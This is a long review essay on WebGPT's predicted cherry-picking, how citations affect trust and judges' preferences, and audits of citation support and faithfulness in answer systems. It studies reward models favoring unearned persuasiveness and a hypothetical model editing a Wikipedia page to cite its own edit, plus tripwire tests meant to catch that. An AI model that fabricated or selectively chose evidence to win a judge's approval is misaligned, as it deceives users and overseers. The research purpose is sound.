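*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that errors in the reward model outweigh the benefits of further sampling somewhere beyond 64 to 256 attempts. WebGPT was at the bottom of that range, and its own checks found no decline in labelers' approval. But the example would still hold if the reward model predicted the labelers' preferences perfectly, as long as the labelers themselves preferred one-sided answers.

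In practice, a preference for selective evidence would be mixed with preferences for accuracy, relevance and clarity. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a score is the sum of the quality one wants, $X$, and an independent quantity, $Z$, that one does not. If both follow bell curves, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$E[X] + \left(s - E[X] - E[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

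They meant the formula for a proxy for labelers' approval, but it can also describe approval as a proxy for something else. Let $X$ be how well the evidence supports an answer, and $Z$ how much more convincing the answer seems than that evidence warrants. If $X$ varies four times as much as $Z$, four-fifths of any gain in score is real improvement and one-fifth is unearned persuasiveness. Best-of-64 would then make answers better on average, but also more persuasive than they deserve to be, which is compatible with everything Nakano and colleagues measured. The outlook is worse if $X$ and $Z$ are not independent, because leaving out contrary evidence may raise $Z$ by lowering $X$.

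### Selection and anticipation

Best-of-64 can favor answers that labelers find convincing even if the model doesn't anticipate their reactions and choose evidence to suit them. The phrase "expect labelers to find convincing" suggests that it does, but the browsing model produced its 64 answers without any information about their scores. The labelers' preferences affected the result only when the reward model chose among those answers. In the invented example, the share of one-sided answers would return to 5% without this selection.

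Reinforcement learning changes the browsing model, so a rare way of choosing quotations that earns high scores can spread over many rounds of training and will persist even when the model gives only one answer. Much of WebGPT's reinforcement learning, however, trained the model to write answers rather than choose quotations. After each full episode, the researchers added 15 shorter ones in which the model wrote new answers from the same references, because this made training about twice as efficient. The system behind the main results did not use reinforcement learning.

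Neither method requires a model to predict which passages a particular judge would find convincing. A model that had learned enough about people to do so could apply that ability to questions and judges unlike any in its training. OpenAI warned in its announcement of WebGPT that "a sufficiently capable model" would do this, but none of the 2021 results show WebGPT doing it.

Sampling only a single answer can help show where one-sidedness comes from. If the one-sidedness disappears, selecting among several answers was responsible. If it remains, the browsing model itself produces one-sided answers, though it may have learned to do so from the demonstrators rather than from the reward. To look for signs that the model anticipates a judge's reaction, a researcher could describe different judges to it, such as a specialist and a layperson with strong opinions, and see whether its choice of evidence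 changes for the same question. A change would not be conclusive, because a good explanation should also suit its audience, but it would be a reason to check what the model left out for each judge.

### The "early signs"

Nakano and colleagues saw "early signs" of cherry-picking in how WebGPT usually accepted a question's implicit assumptions and, more generally, seemed to be influenced by the question's stance. They worried that this would strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

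Accepting a question's assumption is plausibly connected to cherry-picking. Someone who asks why something happened presumably thinks that it did, and an answer that agrees can easily be made to look well supported. But a model can accept the assumption without suppressing the evidence against it, because it may never have found that evidence.

To look at the effect of stance more closely, the researchers ran a small experiment with ten well-known conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For each, they wrote one skeptical question, one neutral question, and one that assumed the belief was true. For the moon landing, the questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. All three sizes of WebGPT answered the 60 questions, from the smallest with best-of-4 to the largest with best-of-64.

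The researchers first checked the answers for accuracy, counting an answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims could not easily be verified. Across model sizes, questions that took the belief for granted tended to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones. Nakano and colleagues called this "suggestive evidence" and said the sample was too small for definite conclusions. Each model answered only 20 questions of each stance, so a single answer changes the accuracy rate by five percentage points.

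The questions also differed in more than their stance. A question about when the moon landing happened has an easily verified answer, but no direct answer to why the government faked it can be true. The neutral question about "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" asked who composed it, while the affirming one asked how old Mozart was when he composed it, although he didn't. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore reflect how hard the questions were, rather than a tendency to agree with the person asking.

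The second measure was more relevant to that tendency. The researchers recorded whether each answer explicitly affirmed or refuted the belief, or did neither. An answer that first affirmed the belief but then called it a myth counted as a refutation. All three models refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers found no clear evidence that the question's stance affected this.

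The largest model's answers were selected from the most samples, yet they agreed with the question less often than the smaller models' answers did. This is only weak evidence that best-of-*n* did not strongly reward agreement. Model size and the number of samples increased together, so the larger model's greater knowledge could have outweighed any effect of selection. The experiment did not test the same models without selection, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

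The choice of topics makes the result harder to generalize. Plenty of web pages debunk famous conspiracy theories and misconceptions, and labelers would recognize many of these claims as false, so the incentive to cherry-pick should be weakest on these topics. An obscure medical or historical claim would be a harder test.

Neither measure covered the references, and an answer's accuracy does not show whether its quotations were selected fairly. The browsing record shows every page the model opened and every passage it quoted, so researchers could have checked this more directly. They could have counted how often the model read contrary evidence without quoting it, and compared the results with and without best-of-*n*. Nakano and colleagues reported no such count.

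OpenAI's announcement likewise said there were already signs of cherry-picking, and referred readers to some "questions about boats". None of the 60 questions in the experiment is about boats, so these were separate examples. Individual examples could show that cherry-picking occurred, but not how often or why.

### Other reasons to accept an assumption

The search engine could produce the same behavior without any influence from the labelers. When asked how to train crows to bring gifts, WebGPT searched for almost the same words. If a question is based on a false belief, searching for its wording will tend to find pages that share the belief or at least its vocabulary. Bing's bias toward reliable sites counteracts this only if those sites discuss the claim. Nakano and colleagues recognized that the amount of skeptical and affirming material on the web could affect the results, and listed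 this as a topic for future research.

The model had also learned from people, who are sensitive to how a question is framed. A demonstrator with about 15 minutes would normally try to answer a question rather than dispute it. People also quote selectively, even without a reward model. On the question of why certain words are "bad", the largest model's answer was about taboos and strong emotions. A human demonstrator, quoting three passages from two pages, wrote about obscenity law and the racist history of certain insults. Each answer covers a part of the subject that the other almost entirely leaves out.

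Another small study in the WebGPT paper found a cultural bias in answers produced without best-of-*n* selection. The researchers asked the imitation model what a wedding looks like and collected 64 answers. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, though seven of these still included details typical of a Western wedding. Selection could not have caused this bias, and the researchers suggested GPT-3's original training data, the search results, the contractors and themselves as possible sources. The answer with the highest reward-model score was one of two that said there is no typical American wedding. In this one case, selection would have favored an answer with an explicit qualification, although that answer still took America as its starting point.

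The unfamiliarity of the questions may also have contributed, as Nakano and colleagues suspected it did on TruthfulQA. But false assumptions were not new to a model trained mostly on ELI5. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) examined about 8,400 questions from the same Reddit forum and found that roughly a quarter rested on a false assumption. One questioner asked how electric current is stored in power plants, though it is not stored there. An earlier study put the share at 10%, but it did not count assumptions that were only partly wrong.

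Yu and colleagues also found that false assumptions in questions are hard to correct. The systems they tested were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed, but had difficulty determining whether the assumption was true. Much of this difficulty came from retrieval, because a page on the right topic often does not address the specific misunderstanding. The most upvoted Reddit replies often do, and Yu and colleagues used them to find the errors. WebGPT could not read those replies because Reddit was blocked.

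Human judges also had trouble identifying false assumptions. Even with the top Reddit reply to consult, pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a question contained one. WebGPT's labelers had no such reply, and they could easily miss a false assumption if neither answer in a comparison challenged it. They would then reward the better-supported of two mistaken answers. This weakness in the training could teach a model to accept false assumptions in questions, even if the model had not passed over any contrary evidence.

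The same behavior appears in later systems whose training differed from WebGPT's. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter article, reports a test in which models with web search answered questions that researchers had altered to include false premises. xAI's Grok 4 was accurate on 70% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 19%. Such a large difference between two capable models suggests that accepting false premises depends heavily on how a developer trains and instructs a model, and that greater capability does not automatically prevent it. In the wider test, failure to retrieve the right information was the most common cause of errors, accounting for 39% of them.

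Given these alternatives, the "early signs" are weak evidence for cherry-picking specifically. WebGPT did tend to accept the assumptions in questions, and a reward for convincing references could contribute to that. The search engine, the demonstrators and the difficulty of finding a correction could also contribute, and the 2021 experiments were not designed to separate these causes. The case that training rewards selective quotation rests mainly on the structure of the training and on how labelers react when choosing between a fair answer and one that only looks stronger.

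### A model that writes its own reference

Nakano and colleagues also considered a more extreme possibility, that a model could create its evidence instead of selecting it. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms on websites, it could have edited a Wikipedia article and quoted its own edit as a reference.

The safeguards described so far would not have caught this. The software would have found the quoted words on the page, the labeler would have seen an extract from a familiar and generally reliable website, and the extract would have supported the claim. The reward model would have received the same text, with nothing in it to lower the score. Only someone who checked the article's editing history would have noticed anything wrong.

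No human demonstrator would have shown the model how to edit a website to support its answer, so imitation alone would be unlikely to produce this behavior. Nakano and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it if the model stumbled on it. One accidental success would earn a high score and make the model more likely to try again, even if it did not understand that it was deceiving anyone. The edit would also remain on the website after the episode ended, where it could mislead other readers.

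The WebGPT researchers considered the risk from the model itself very low, because its abilities seemed far below those needed to get around the limits of its browser. OpenAI's announcement added that even searching and following links can have side effects, and that the company was working on internal safeguards.

Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to rise with a model's capability. Developers would have to show that giving a model web access was safe, including during training, when the model is still trying out behavior that nobody has reviewed. As one precaution, the researchers suggested tripwire tests, which give a model an apparent opportunity to do something forbidden, such as altering a page it is about to cite, and alert the developers if the model takes it.

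## How citations change what readers and judges believe

WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues warned that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of their citations. Readers might therefore believe more of its remaining errors. The researchers connected this risk with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. They feared that people would overrely on the system and act on its wrong answers.

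On TruthfulQA, at best 42% of GPT-3's answers were false, compared with 25% of WebGPT's. This suggests that readers of WebGPT would pick up more false beliefs on those questions only if they were more than about 1.7 times as likely to accept a false answer from it as from GPT-3.

Nakano and colleagues did not measure how likely readers were to accept the answers, and neither of their ELI5 tests isolated the effect of citations. To isolate it, they would have had to show the same answer with citations to some people and without them to others.

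Research on automation bias began in aviation, long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. A reader of a cherry-picked answer could make both errors by accepting its conclusion and not looking for the evidence it left out.

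Automation bias can be large even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized study that found automation bias in physicians who used a language model for diagnosis. Neither result shows whether citations make automation bias stronger or weaker.

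### Trust, reliance and preference

Trust is a reader's belief that an answer is accurate, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the reader does with the answer, such as adopting it as their own. Preference is a choice between two answers.

Trust, reliance and preference do not always change together. A reader may find an answer more believable because it has a link, then open the link and reject the answer. A judge may prefer the better of two answers while trusting neither. The warning about overreliance concerns users' trust and reliance, but WebGPT's reward model was trained only on preferences. Evidence that citations raise trust therefore does not establish that they make judges prefer an answer.

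### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each group saw no citations, one citation or five. Some groups got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the reply. Other groups got citations picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

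Replies had an average rating of 7.73 without citations and 8.10 with one. Five citations raised the average to 8.17, but the difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the increase held "even when the citations were random", but the evidence is too weak to settle whether random citations are better than none. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, citations added 0.39 points to a reply's rating, but the reply lost 0.27 if they were random, which puts replies with random citations about 0.13 points above replies with none. Applying the same 0.27-point penalty to the unadjusted averages gives a gap of about 0.25 points. Ding and colleagues did not test either difference. Their one direct test covered only replies whose random citations participants had checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for replies without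 citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The regression also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

Participants checked citations in about 10% of the replies that had them (193 of 1,976), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a bracketed number to see a web address. The penalty for random citations is therefore puzzling, because random and valid citations looked identical to anyone who did not check. Checked replies with random citations scored about 0.6 points below the average for all replies with citations. If participants checked one in ten, that would lower the overall average by only about 0.06 points, far less than the 0.27-point penalty. Chance differences between the groups, or between the questions they asked, may account for much of the rest.

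Participants gave lower ratings to replies whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, and suggest that people check when they are already suspicious. Checking may instead have made people suspicious, and the data don't settle which came first. But participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot noticeably less on later questions, so even finding an irrelevant source seems to have had no lasting effect on trust.

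People rated replies to political questions about 0.3 points higher than other replies. Ding and colleagues suggest that people often phrase such questions to fit what they already believe, and then trust a reply that matches those beliefs. This would worsen the problem Nakano and colleagues saw in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions.

A much larger experiment gives better evidence that worthless citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people to represent the US adult population and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions about public affairs. Some participants saw the answers without links, while others saw them with links, some valid and some broken or invented. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and said whether they would share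 it with a friend.

Links increased both trust and willingness to share, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid links. The comparison with no links pooled both kinds, but the lack of a detectable difference between them makes it unlikely that valid links alone produced the increase. The effect of links was stronger among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology.

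The increase in trust was statistically significant for only some of the nine questions, including those on inflation and civilian oversight of the police, but not for those on gun control, immigration or vaccines. The sample for each question was smaller than the full sample, which makes a real effect easier to miss, so these results do not establish that links raise trust on some topics but not others.

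Participants who trusted the AI answers more spent less time evaluating them, which is consistent with the concern about overreliance. But participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw the same answers without links. Links can therefore make an answer more credible and also prompt some readers to look further.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Whether that extra attention protects readers depends on what they do with wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight two-option questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and made half of Theta's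 answers wrong. They also varied whether an answer came with a paragraph of explanation and whether it came with three links.

| What Theta provided | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Rating of Theta's justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
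| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with correct ones by about six. This is the best evidence against the simple claim that citations cause overreliance. But participants also rated wrong answers with links as better justified, even though they agreed with them less often. Participants were also more confident when answers had links, which is harder to interpret, since someone who had read a source and rejected Theta's answer had good reason to feel more certain.

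WebGPT's answers were paragraphs with references, so they most resemble those in the bottom row, which had both an explanation and links. Links also reduced agreement with wrong answers that had an explanation, from 82.8% to 76.9%. But because the explanation had raised agreement, it was still almost as high as for a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor links. Confidence was also highest when answers had both.

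Most participants gained little from the links because they never opened one (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful to begin with.

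Kim and colleagues found that the links, which came from the AI search service Perplexity, were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. They cautioned that broken or worthless links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone correct it.

Selective quotation would weaken the protection in a different way. In this experiment, a participant who doubted a wrong answer could usually open a link and find information that contradicted it. The links in a cherry-picked answer would lead to genuine pages that supported it. Unless those pages also included the contrary evidence, a careful reader who opened every link could end up more convinced than one who opened none.

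### Votes for answers with more citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of preferences. It collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 through a public website where people ask a question, read replies from two anonymous AI models with web search, and vote for the better one. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and chose their own questions, only about a fifth of which asked for a simple fact.

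The researchers analyzed the votes with a version of the formula behind WebGPT's reward model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $x$ is the normalized difference between their replies in some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature predicts votes. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage between two equally strong models would raise the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The same advantage in length, with a $\beta$ of 0.334, would raise it to about 58%.

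To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, the researchers took roughly 100 conversations from each of eight types of request. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to split each reply into claims and match each claim with its citation. They then gave Gemini the text of the cited page and had it label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of the labels.

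The number of supporting citations predicted votes with a coefficient of 0.285, and the number of irrelevant citations with one of 0.273. In the 50–50 example, either would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that users may respond to the presence of citations, whether or not the sources support the claims.

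The researchers also stressed that their analysis was "purely correlational". A reply with many citations, relevant or not, may be longer and more detailed, and people may vote for the detail. The researchers don't mention adjusting for length in their description of the model that produced the 0.285 and 0.273. The labels are also uncertain because Gemini had no option for partial support. The researchers found that some "irrelevant" citations pointed to pages on a related subject, or accompanied claims that departed only slightly from the source. A voter who accepted one may have made a small mistake, or none that mattered for the question.

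The finding also does not address cherry-picking, because Gemini would label accurate citations as supporting even if the reply had left out contrary evidence. No study in this group tested whether people prefer a selective set of genuine, relevant sources to a fair one. The votes suggest that many people judge citations by their appearance, which would make a selective set hard to recognize.

Voters' preferences in sources also differed from the standards developers had set for paid raters. GopherCite's raters were told to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, but voters rated replies that cited Wikipedia slightly below others, and those that cited technology sites, blogs and social media slightly above. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing replies and suggested that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough. If so, voters would have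 been judging usefulness rather than reliability.

### Researchers who could open the sources

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reached a different result with specialist judges. They analyzed 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on AI-written answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a comparison drew on the same retrieved documents, and the 102 researchers who judged them could look up the cited sources.

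The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity. If $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that point to source $i$, its diversity is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, while four to the same paper give 0. The statistical model also adjusted for answer length, the amount of unique content in each answer, and the age of the cited work, and it allowed for differences among AI models, subjects and question types.

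Increasing an answer's advantage in diversity by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excluded zero (0.06 to 3.5 points). The same increase in its advantage in number of citations had a much clearer effect, lowering the chance by 3.5 points.

The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5. The annotators also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations did not match the reference list. They could see a mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty shows that they paid attention to how an answer uses citations, but not necessarily to what the sources contain.

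### Why the votes point in different directions

The two studies conflict partly because they counted different things. If one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers twice each, both have a diversity of 2, but the second has twice as many citations. Hou and colleagues' coefficient for number of citations describes this kind of difference, where the number rises but diversity does not. Citing four further papers instead would raise both number and diversity, which would have opposite effects. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate number from diversity, so their voters may have liked a wider range of sources rather than more citations.

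Length could explain more of the gap. Search Arena's voters favored longer replies, which have more room for citations, so a statistical model that omits length can attribute some of its effect to citations. Hou and colleagues included both in their model and found that length had no significant influence on SciArena's researchers. In ResearchQA, length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, but having more citations still lowered that chance when the model included length.

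Expertise is also a plausible reason. A researcher who knows a field can recognize a citation that adds nothing, while a newcomer may take every citation as a sign of thorough work. The two groups also judged different kinds of questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the researchers voted differently. Search Arena's users asked for recommendations, creative writing and help with practical problems, and the number of citations had no significant effect on their votes about practical guidance. The effect was largest for requests for analysis, which are closer to the questions the researchers asked.

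The researchers' access to sources would matter only if they used it. Ding's participants checked few citations, most of Kim's opened none, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can use "lazy or heuristic" methods to judge citations. A better test would randomly vary the citations in otherwise identical answers, show them to specialists and non-specialists, and record which sources each person opened. This would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of access and remove the influence of answer length.

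WebGPT's labelers only partly resemble either group. Like Search Arena's users, most were not specialists in the questions they judged. But they had instructions to check claims against the quoted passages, so an irrelevant reference should have been easier for them to catch than a link to an unopened page. Search Arena is better evidence about how WebGPT's answers might have affected the public than about what its reward model learned.

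### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models instead of human judges because the models can compare answers quickly and cheaply. If developers train another model on those verdicts, its answers can reflect how the judge weighs citations. Researchers had already identified an "authority bias" in such judges when *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for it by adding references to books, websites and quotations from famous people.

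Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs of answers that the researchers had judged. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations as criteria, but the models could not open the sources. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The table below shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning on the SciArena questions. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

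| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

All four models favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork penalized additional citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference about the number. Skywork was also the only one of the four built specifically to judge answers, and the only one that did not favor longer answers. Given the same candidates, best-of-*n* would tend to select answers with fewer citations if Skywork were the judge, and longer answers if Gemma were.

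A preference for diverse citations can still reward cherry-picking, because it measures how many sources an answer cites, not what those sources conclude. Five favorable studies from five journals score higher than one favorable study and one unfavorable one. Training on this preference could therefore produce answers that look broadly researched but present only one side.

On ResearchQA, none of the four models significantly penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, although the human judges did. In another test, however, Hou and colleagues changed the publication years or scrambled the words in the titles in one answer's reference list, leaving its text unchanged. Every model became less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.

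The reactions were not larger when the error was more obvious. Replacing the years with wrong but possible past years hurt an answer more than replacing them with future years, which no real publication could have. One possible reason is that the past years made the sources look older. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o favored answers labeled as coming from 2025 over those labeled 1950, and that on ELI5 questions it favored answers attributed to an expert. However, those labels described the answers rather than their sources, and none of Hou and colleagues' four judges showed a significant preference for newer citations on SciArena.

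The models' preferences changed least when the researchers shuffled the web addresses in a reference list so that titles no longer led to the right pages, an error anyone who followed a link would have noticed. Preferences shifted by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for just two of the four models. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges tools to open the cited documents. Such tools would expose a wrong address or an unsupported claim, but not necessarily an omission.

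## Unsupported and one-sided citations in later answer systems

Since 2021, researchers have audited many systems that answer questions with citations. They have found numerous faults, but most of those they measured differ from the one Nakano and colleagues predicted.

An unsupported citation points to a page that does not back up the claim. An auditor can detect it by comparing the page with the sentence that cites it. An after-the-fact citation points to a page that the model did not use to produce its answer but attached afterward because it seemed to match. The page may well support the claim, so reading it does not reveal the problem. Researchers have to alter what the model reads and see whether the citation changes. One-sided quotation is the cherry-picking that Nakano and colleagues predicted. To detect it, an auditor has to know what other evidence the system could have used. The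 rate of unsupported citations therefore does not show whether their prediction was right.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have enough support:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that need a citation}}$$

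Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{F + P}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of citations and $F$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $P$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, in cases where the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", whereas WebGPT's labelers could accept common knowledge without one.

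Suppose an answer about cycling has four sentences and five citations. The first sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. The second sentence has one citation, which fully supports it. The third has two irrelevant citations, and the fourth has none. Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. With $F = 1$, $P = 2$ and $N = 5$, precision is 60%.

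Neither measure detects omissions. In the earlier example about standing desks, the answer that quoted only the two favorable trials would score 100% on both. No quoted passage supported the fairer answer's closing remark about the size of the trials. If its other three sentences were well sourced, its recall would be 75%. A developer choosing by citation recall would therefore pick the one-sided answer.

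### Search assistants in early 2023

Liu and colleagues asked each of four search assistants 1,450 questions between late February and late March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, ELI5 posts, debate topics and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid annotators judged the responses.

| System, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
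|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Perceived usefulness was lowest for the system with the most precise citations and highest for the one with the least precise. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. That figure matches the averages in the table, so it is based on four data points. Recall did not follow this pattern, since Perplexity had the highest recall and the second-highest usefulness.

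Liu and colleagues explain this result without assuming that people prefer answers with misleading citations. Some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate even when the text did not fit the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were correct but its answer was little help. The annotators also rated usefulness before they examined any citations, whereas WebGPT's labelers were told to check support first. A reward based on ratings like these could favor poor citations, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether selective evidence is more persuasive.

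### Support in research agents

Research agents run many searches and turn the results into a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

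A language model made these judgments, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of them. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have lowered the scores. The model judged each pair of claim and source separately, so the result is closer to citation precision than to recall, and comparing it directly with the 2023 figures would be misleading.

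Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, including searches and page visits, that two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in training cannot explain the decline, because each model was the same at every limit. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have more material to combine.

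In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues used logs to find where such errors begin in three open-source systems, each with several models that pass notes to one another. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

These low scores had different causes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the labels of internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began in the component that assembles the final report, and most of those were missing or incomplete citations rather than inventions. Telling that component not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks, although standard errors of three to four points leave the size of the gain uncertain. These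 faults can therefore arise from how a system passes information along, even without any reward for convincing a judge.

### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model retrieved documents to write from. A model that has learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that first and then look for a document that agrees. The citation would be correct, but it would misrepresent where the answer came from.

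Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. The model first answered a question from five retrieved documents. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer into a different document and asked again. If the model cited the altered document, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than citing what it had used.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates measure responses to planted text, so they do not mean that 57% of citations in ordinary use are added after the fact.

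In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a control that the original lacked. They compared each altered set of passages with the same set without the planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere. After planting, 79% to 90% of the new answers still cited the passage somewhere, but all the answers cited it without planting, so the planted words do not explain the high rate.

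When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages the answer had not cited, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases across four sets of questions. In one example, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited that summary instead. They acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might count as following instructions in such cases, because the altered passage does contain the words.

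The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original, and the test would probably have caught a change of seven percentage points. The one clear difference was that R-Search, one of the agents, did three points worse on one set. A reward for correct answers doesn't penalize a model for citing the wrong passage, so there is little reason to expect improvement. WebGPT's reward, by contrast, did depend on the references.

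### One-sided answers to contested questions

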